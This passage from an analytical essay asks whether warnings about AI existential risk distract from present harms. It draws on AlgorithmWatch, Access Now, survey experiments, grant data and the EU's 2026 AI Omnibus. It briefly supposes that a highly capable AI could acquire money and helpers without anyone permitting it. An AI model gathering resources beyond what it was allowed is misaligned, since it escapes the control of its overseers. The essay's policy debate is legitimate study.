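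A harsher explanation is that AI companies encourage the distraction because it benefits them. Kayser-Bril (2026) argues this in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decision-making. He begins with the cigarette executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953, when evidence against smoking was mounting. They decided to call for more research rather than dispute the findings, and other industries later copied them. He argues that AI executives do something new by playing up a catastrophe that might happen one day, which makes the documented faults of their current products look small.

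Kayser-Bril's main example is from 2023, when EU legislators were negotiating the AI Act and politicians were discussing problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. In March, some executives, including Elon Musk, called for a moratorium on new language models, but Kayser-Bril says none of them observed it. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the industry leaders' warning about extinction and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules the companies had designed in the United States. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

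This sequence of events is suggestive, but it doesn't show what caused what. The pressure for competitiveness, which Access Now lists separately, would explain the watering down just as well. Kayser-Bril himself doubts there was a secret plan and thinks it more likely that executives saw how well the story worked and pushed ahead.

Telling politicians that your product might kill everyone is also a risky way to avoid regulation. It makes sense only if the companies can steer the response towards rules they write themselves, or rules that apply only to machines they haven't built yet. Timnit Gebru alleges the first strategy in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). She says that technology leaders market unreliable systems as superintelligent while lobbying for "self-policing", so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws. Amba Kak, who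 directs the AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, similarly says in the institute's *AI Isn’t Omnipotent. It’s Janky* that the companies' real fear is regulation today.

### Who gets to define the risk

Talk of superintelligence can also direct attention to the wrong people. *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a 2023 editorial in Nature, complained that doomsday talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Someone whom an algorithm has wrongly cut off from benefits knows a good deal about what AI does to people, but is unlikely to be invited to a meeting about runaway superintelligence.

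Domino and Weedon (2026), in *Who Is AI Risk For?*, explain how this can happen without anybody intending it. Someone has to choose which risks to name and measure, but technical language makes the results of those choices look like objective properties of a model. Once officials see risk as a technical problem, they look for technical fixes and have less to say about who is responsible or what remedy victims should get. This argument is closer to Access Now's concern than a count of headlines is, because rights-based regulation is mostly about responsibility and remedies, and a government could neglect both even if it spent twice as much time on AI.

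AlgorithmWatch had made its own case about influence seven months before Kayser-Bril's article, in a very different tone. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that the organisation takes long-term risks seriously, but they object to the "outsized attention" that superintelligence receives while highly capable models already need governing. They also report that Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in effective altruism, had directed $336 million to AI safety research. Its fellowship programme placed a technology adviser with the US senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy in 2023 and 2024. This is good evidence of access, but it doesn't show what Heinrich would otherwise have worked on.

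Loi and colleagues add that concern about existential risk suits investors, since companies lose nothing in the near term by worrying about it. Profits are safe if the machines stay under control and no longer matter if they don't. But this argument applies better to research grants than to the boldest demands of AI-risk advocates. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asked for a six-month pause in training the largest models, which would have cost their makers a lot of money.

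### Four alleged effects and three questions

Critics had mostly made the distraction argument in interviews and opinion pieces, so a group of philosophers restated it with explicit premises in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025). Their version begins with four effects that critics attribute to talk of existential risk. The second premise is that talk with these effects distracts from the harms AI causes today. The philosophers ask the same three questions about each effect. One of the group, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which has an obvious stake in the answers.

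| Alleged effect | Does it exist? | Does talk of existential risk cause it? | Would it distract from present harms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion | No evidence. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not shown. Money can support work on both |
| Executives dominate policy debate and call for self-regulation | Partly. Academics and civil society also speak up | Probably not. Executives already had power and money | It could, but this is common in profitable industries |
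| Companies frame debate around future risks | Little evidence | Probably not. Companies use other tactics | Somewhat, if they play down current harms |
| Politicians aim laws at future AI | Recent laws suggest not | The evidence points the other way | In principle |

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, but concede that there may be some trade-offs. For example, cleaning biased or toxic material out of training data is a sensible priority for someone worried about discrimination, but someone worried about extinction might consider it useless.

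Their answer on investment is convincing, because ChatGPT gave investors a far better reason to invest than any warning did. Their answer on how companies frame the debate is much weaker. They point out that Google took an image generator offline after it produced biased and inaccurate pictures, and that OpenAI, according to whistleblowers, used restrictive agreements to stop staff from reporting safety risks to regulators. Neither fact counts against Kayser-Bril, who accuses the industry of talking freely about a distant apocalypse while keeping quiet about the particular dangers of its products.

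The finding that companies rarely frame debate around the future is also out of date. In September 2026 Domino and Weedon wrote that warnings from the leaders of top AI companies had dominated mainstream discussion of AI risk for two weeks. Lennard (2026) argued in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that presenting a choice between apocalypse and redemption means asking the public to ignore data centres and AI weapons.

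The reconstruction also doesn't include limited attention among its four effects. Access Now blames advocacy groups and tired regulators more than executives, so its version of the distraction claim could hold even if none of the four effects were real. Swoboda and colleagues do reply that attention isn't always zero-sum, but they take that point from elsewhere and discuss it only briefly.

### Whether attention is a fixed pool

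Häggström spends more time on it. He treats AI safety, which is mainly about existential risk, and AI ethics, which is mainly about present harms, as two parts of one larger field. Leaving aside work that belongs to both, the change in attention to ethics is

$$\Delta_{\text{ethics}} = \Delta_{\text{whole field}} - \Delta_{\text{safety}}$$

If the total amount of coverage is fixed, every newspaper article about AI safety means one fewer about AI ethics. But alarm about extinction may persuade editors that AI in general deserves more coverage. If safety gains ten articles a month, ethics gains five when the whole field gains fifteen, but loses four when the field gains only six. Häggström says it is far from obvious whether ethics should gain or lose coverage, and that only evidence can settle it. He admits that his sympathies are mostly with AI safety.

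There are reasons to expect some spillover. As *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) points out, ethics researchers who want transparency and safety researchers who want to interpret a model's inner workings are both trying to understand an opaque system. A regulator with the power to inspect models could use it for both purposes. The spillover is likely to be much smaller for issues such as biometric surveillance, because a ban on face-scanning cameras needs no new insight into neural networks, and a regulator of advanced models might have no authority over the police who use the cameras.

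The two camps in AI may be competing for status. Limited attention can't explain why their quarrel is so bitter, because every cause competes with every other for money and headlines, yet few people accuse campaigners for better hospitals of distracting from climate change. A government that acts on extinction risk treats the people who warned of it as authorities and is likely to listen to them on other AI questions too. Their critics lose standing, and so do the causes those critics care about. If this is right, work on present harms could suffer even while total attention to AI grew.

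Access Now's post fits this explanation only in part. It says that efforts to spread the benefits of AI more evenly also pull focus away from harms, so Access Now does apply the logic of limited attention to a cause it likes. But the post calls the desire to spread those benefits "understandable", whereas it links the fringe of the existential-risk groups to racist and eugenicist philosophies. People can also have motives other than status for calling something a distraction. An engineer campaigning for clean water would soon use the word if interviewers kept asking her about a curse on the well, even if she envied no one.

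Häggström found that demands for the other side to be quiet come overwhelmingly from the ethics side. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers, considers replacement by cleverer machines a more serious threat than bias. But he added that bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently". Häggström accuses Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres of leaving out the end of that remark when they quoted it. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) also argued for discussing both kinds of threat.

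### The opposite complaint

Talk of superintelligence is unlikely to exhaust regulators who don't believe in the danger. People who fear superintelligence often think the world ignores them. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, describes the response to the threat as denial, mockery and resignation in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023). *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, notes that policymakers are inclined to dismiss such concerns as overblown and speculative.

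A company can also use present harms as an excuse. Swoboda and colleagues quote Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, as making the distraction argument. He said that current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. This position was convenient for a company building advanced AI, just as talk of extinction may be convenient for its rivals. The industry therefore doesn't have one strategy, and an executive's motives are a poor guide to which risks are real. Häggström uses the term "accelerationists" for people who play down both kinds of risk and fear regulation more than either. He thinks ethics and safety researchers should ally against them.

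### What the claim assumes about the risk

Calling something a distraction normally implies that it matters less than whatever it displaces. Access Now assumes this when it says that the risks will never materialise. Nature's editors did too when they contrasted existential risks with "actual risks", a phrase quoted in Price and Connelly's reply, *Nature and the Machines* (2023). If extinction is a real possibility, it is one of the actual risks, so the contrast fails. Häggström likewise argues that there is a strong case for spending the money elsewhere if existential risk is imaginary, but that silencing the people who work on it would be a serious mistake if it is real.

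Richards and colleagues' argument depends on the risk being very small, though not zero. They compare it to an asteroid strike, on which governments spend relatively little because it is so improbable. Their argument also depends on the checkpoints working, which Swoboda and colleagues doubt. A machine far better than people at planning and persuasion could probably find money and helpers without anyone deliberately permitting it, so the most important checkpoints are the ones before anybody builds it. The rapid progress in software since 2020 doesn't prove Richards and colleagues wrong about factories and power stations, but it makes it less safe to wait until those are automated before worrying.

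The complaint about companies does not depend on that assumption. An executive can use a real danger to escape liability for a faulty product, just as a chemical company might talk about the risk of a future explosion to avoid questions about what it is pouring into a river. The remedy is to enforce pollution law, which a regulator can do without deciding how likely the explosion is. The complaint about who gets a hearing does not depend on the assumption either. People harmed by AI systems should have a say in how governments regulate those systems, even if superintelligence is two years away.

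The conflict with human rights also survives, but only against some AI-risk advocates. Loi and colleagues aim it at longtermism, which they define as the idea that far-future effects should dominate our decisions. Suppose that a policy lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, and that a trillion people will live in future if humanity survives. The expected benefit is

$$10^{-6} \times 10^{12} = 10^{6}$$

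or a million lives. Few laws against discrimination could promise anything similar, although the one in a million is a guess. A believer in human rights rejects the whole comparison, because no sum of benefits elsewhere can justify violating someone's basic rights. Anyone who uses this arithmetic to rank policies will tend to put present harms last, even if the guess happens to be right.

Häggström still accepts the longtermist argument but has grown less keen on using it in public, because he thinks people alive now could die from AI within years. Someone who believes this can reject calculations about a trillion future lives and still want governments to act. The right to life is a human right, so a rights-based regulator would have to assess how likely the danger is before leaving it off the agenda.

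## Evidence on whether the distraction happens

The distraction could happen in individuals or in institutions. People might care less about biased software after reading an article on extinction. Legislators and funders might do less about present harms, whatever the public thinks. Experiments so far have tested only the effect on individuals.

### What five headlines do to people's worries

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the largest test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first used 3,000 Americans, the second 3,000 people split equally between the United States and the United Kingdom, and the third 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one experiment.

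In each of Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments, one group read five headlines with short opening texts about existential threats from AI. A second group read about immediate risks, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi took real news stories and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how big its impact would be if it happened.

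The existential headlines did make people more worried about existential risk. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people, they should have lowered the ratings for immediate harms. These are the changes that Hoes and Gilardi found in those ratings:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted *P* |
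|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The *P*-value is the chance of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they tested many hypotheses, and some would look significant by luck. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05.

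Only one of the seven changes supports the distraction claim. In the second study, people who had read about existential threats thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, and this result narrowly missed the usual threshold. The third study deserves more weight because it was larger and each participant rated every statement, not just one chosen at random. It found a slight rise instead. Its unadjusted *P*-value was 0.45, which corresponds to an effect 0.755 times its standard error, so the approximate 95% range for the effect is

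$$0.11 \pm 1.96 \times \frac{0.11}{0.755} \approx 0.11 \pm 0.29$$

or from −0.18 to +0.40. That excludes a fall as large as the 0.42 points in the second study, though not a very small one.

Friedrich's *More evidence x-risk amplifies action against current AI* (2023) describes an earlier, much smaller experiment with similar results. It surveyed 82 people, described as students in AI Safety Fundamentals' abstract, *Are AI safety and AI ethics memetic rivals*. Some answered questions about AI safety first, and others started with AI bias. Starting with safety did not reduce concern about bias on any measure, and it increased support for policies against bias. People who worried more about one also tended to worry more about the other (correlation 0.28).

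Friedrich did the research for a course on AI safety, and 82 students are too few to settle much. The order of the questions may also have affected the answers, because someone who has just told a researcher that AI is dangerous may not want to seem relaxed about it on the next page.

Neither experiment closely resembles a legislator's situation. A participant can rate both kinds of risk nine out of ten, because ratings use up no time or money. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank risks and to say which policies they supported, but their published test of distraction relies on the ratings. Reading five headlines is also very different from following years of coverage. By 2024 the control group had lived through a year of prominent warnings about extinction, so any slow effect of that coverage would already have been present in every group. In the University of Zurich's *Current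 AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had once made the distraction argument, said when the study came out that he had been wrong. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier, and he thought events had not confirmed the fear about advocacy groups and policy either. Freire, Nahon and colleagues are more cautious in their September 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. They conclude that the Zurich experiments count against a simple version of the claim about individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise, regulators' attention and institutional agendas. They also cite researchers who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible.

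### Searches, grants and a summit in 2023

Häggström cites Erich Grunewald's early attempt to study institutions, which looked at what happened after warnings about extinction received heavy news coverage in spring 2023. Grunewald worked in AI governance and disclosed that he was closer to people who focus on existential risk than to those who focus on present harms.

He began with Google searches, using a statistical model meant to separate interest in existential risk from interest in AI generally. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of their usual variation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, an American group that campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3 standard deviations. Searches for "algorithmic bias" rose by 0.2, which was not reliably different from zero. Searches for "copyright" fell by 0.3, with an uncertainty range of −0.4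 to −0.1, which excludes zero. Searches for "AI ethics" also fell, by a barely detectable 0.1.

The search data are mixed. Grunewald called the result weak evidence and admitted that his model was not accurate, since unmeasured events could have influenced several kinds of search at once. Copyright is a particularly poor test because people look it up for many reasons unrelated to AI.

Money is a better measure of institutional support than searches. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, up from a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. It also gave $1.1 million over two years to the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded. In November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, as Grunewald noted, so some of these decisions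 may have been under way before the warnings. The grants show that funding for this work didn't collapse, but not how much the work would have received without talk of extinction.

The main American AI policy of that year was President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, which a government distracted by extinction might have neglected. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had herself warned that talk of hypothetical harms diverts legislators' attention, but she called the order "quite comprehensive".

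President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 and three days later issued a new one calling for the removal of barriers to American AI innovation. The revocation ended both the order's protections against discrimination and its requirement that developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government. If fear of superintelligence had been pushing rights aside, the reporting requirement should have survived. Instead, the same argument about innovation was used against both, as we would expect from Häggström's proposal for an alliance between ethics and safety researchers.

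The United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 gives the distraction claim more support. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, while the fourth covered democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality together. The organisers said that national governments and existing international processes were better placed to deal with present harms. This reasoning has some merit, because a benefits office that wrongly cuts people off is mostly a matter for national law, whereas a dangerous model could affect every country.

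Concern about advanced AI clearly determined the agenda here. But the British government called the summit because of that concern. Without it, the government would probably have held no summit, rather than one about human rights. Protection of human rights would have suffered if ministers had treated the summit as a substitute for legislation at home, but who had a seat at a two-day conference can't show whether they did.

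### What the EU wrote into its rules

If the distraction is weakening rights-based regulation, it should be easiest to find in European law, where Access Now does much of its work. CEPS (2024), a Brussels think tank, warned in January 2024 that fear of a rogue superintelligence was increasingly influencing how decision makers saw AI. It was also relieved that the AI Act did not mention the risk of extinction, which Ursula von der Leyen had raised a few months earlier. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) likewise describes the Act as concentrating on present harms rather than speculative future ones.

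That is awkward for their thesis that stories about catastrophe can narrow governments' choices. They reached it by analysing one text from each of three camps: AI-risk advocates, critics of present harms, and enthusiasts who want AI to develop faster. This is a good way to find out what each camp wants, but it can't show which camp's wishes became law.

Friedrich goes further and suggests that the warnings may have sped up the Act. After the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause, a group of members of the European Parliament wrote their own version, even though they were sceptical about extinction, and Friedrich thinks this may have helped. This is a guess, but at least as plausible as the opposite guess that the letter used up the Parliament's energy.

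The best European evidence for the distraction claim is the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the Act. Its chapter on the most advanced models requires every signatory to assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Fundamental rights appear in a broader list that companies consult when looking for further risks, which gives companies more discretion over how to treat them.

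Concern about very capable AI clearly influenced this ranking, and someone who puts rights first has good reason to dislike it. But loss of control is only one of the four named risks, and people can worry about cyberattacks without believing in superintelligence. The code also applies only to companies that develop general-purpose models. The Act's separate rules for high-risk systems cover an employer who uses software to reject job applicants, and the code's ranking does not weaken those rules. The EU has since delayed them for other reasons.

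### The AI Omnibus

High-risk systems under the Act include software for hiring, education, credit, policing and border control. Their suppliers must assess risks, keep records and make sure that people can oversee the system. The first of these duties were due to begin in August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them in a bill known as the AI Omnibus, which became law in July 2026. It made several changes:

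- The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months late.
- The duties for AI built into products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028, 12 months late.
- AI in machinery comes mainly under machinery safety law instead of the Act's own high-risk rules.
- Companies that declare their own systems not to be high-risk must still register them publicly, but they have to give less information.
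- The Act now also bans AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material.

The delay is the most serious loss for rights on this list, although the legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the EU did not roll back anything already in force. Someone unfairly rejected by a hiring system in 2026 will not have the protections that the Act was originally due to provide that year.

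DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association, had led industry calls to simplify the Act since early 2025, according to its *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026). In February 2026 DIGITALEUROPE (2026) called the delay urgent because the technical standards companies need to comply would not be ready. It added that makers of machinery, medical technology and industrial software were struggling with overlapping requirements. When the Commission made its proposal, Cyprus Mail's *EU to delay high-risk AI rules until 2027 after Big Tech pushback* (2025) connected it with pressure from large technology companies and worries about Europe's competitiveness. A Commission official insisted that "simplification is not deregulation".

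Critics of the proposal gave much the same account of its origins. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Digital Omnibus reflects key lobbying messaging from large tech companies* presents an analysis by campaigners, who say the digital industry's annual spending on lobbying in the EU grew from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025. They argue that the Commission adopted central messages from Google, Microsoft and Meta, including the message that data protection holds back innovation and growth, and say the companies also had the Trump administration's support.

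Spending on lobbying does not prove that the lobbying worked, and the missing standards were a real problem, because a company can't easily show that it meets a requirement when the standard for it is unfinished. AlgorithmWatch replies in *The AI Omnibus* that the Commission should have finished the standards and guidance instead of reopening the law. The dispute is about competence and commercial pressure, and neither side blames a fear of superintelligence.

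One feature of the law does appear to fit the distraction claim. The EU delayed the rules on hiring and policing while strengthening its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the office now has sole authority over many systems whose developer also makes the underlying model, and it can inspect companies on site. Legislators could therefore appear to have traded protection from present harms for protection from future ones.

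The Parliament's summary gives a more mundane reason: to streamline enforcement by concentrating it in one body. The new powers also cover ordinary products built on general-purpose models, so the office could use them against a chatbot that discriminates today. And lawmakers could have strengthened the AI Office without delaying the rules on hiring software.

Kayser-Bril could argue that years of talking about extinction had given technology executives the standing to ask for favours. That might be true of the largest AI companies, but it wouldn't explain the makers of machinery and medical devices, who had their own costs to complain about and have never claimed to be protecting humanity from superintelligence. Competitiveness and lobbying are enough to explain the delay.

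### Access Now's campaign in 2026

Access Now's campaign against the Omnibus supports that explanation. On 10 February 2026, Access Now published an open letter, *A call to EU legislators*, with more than 50 other organisations and several academics. The letter concerned one provision of the Act, Article 49(2).

A company whose product falls into a high-risk category can avoid the duties for high-risk systems by deciding for itself that the product poses no significant risk. Access Now had warned in 2020 that companies would be tempted to judge their own systems low-risk. Article 49(2) limits this temptation by requiring companies that exempt themselves to record the exemption in a public database. The Commission wanted to delete this requirement.

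The letter says that regulators would then not know how many companies had exempted themselves, and could not notice if one country had 3,000 exemptions and another had six. It also says that honest companies would lose business to competitors that avoided the rules, and that people harmed by a system would not know there was an exemption to challenge. In return, each company would save about two and a half hours of work, worth €100, by the Commission's own estimate.

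This is a strong argument, and it contains no mention of superintelligence or existential risk. The cause it gives is a misguided attempt to cut costs. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities also asked in January to keep the registration requirement. The final law keeps it in the reduced form, so the campaign partly succeeded.

Access Now later opposed the whole bill. It signed an open letter, published by Amnesty International, that asked the EU institutions to reject the Omnibus. After negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, it also contributed to *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint analysis coordinated by European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups. *The AI Omnibus* argues that the deal "emboldens industry lobbying". The Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the law took effect on 27 July.

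These campaigners were trying to explain to legislators why protections were disappearing, and they had good reason to name everyone responsible. Access Now had already called the original Act "a failure for human rights, a victory for industry and law enforcement" in a headline that is still on its page *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, and it did not list AI-risk advocates among the winners.

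The joint analysis does contain a complaint about a different kind of distraction. In its summary, AlgorithmWatch warns that the new bans on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material should not distract from the delays and loopholes elsewhere in the law. The groups agree that the harms these bans target are "real and severe", and AI is already causing them.
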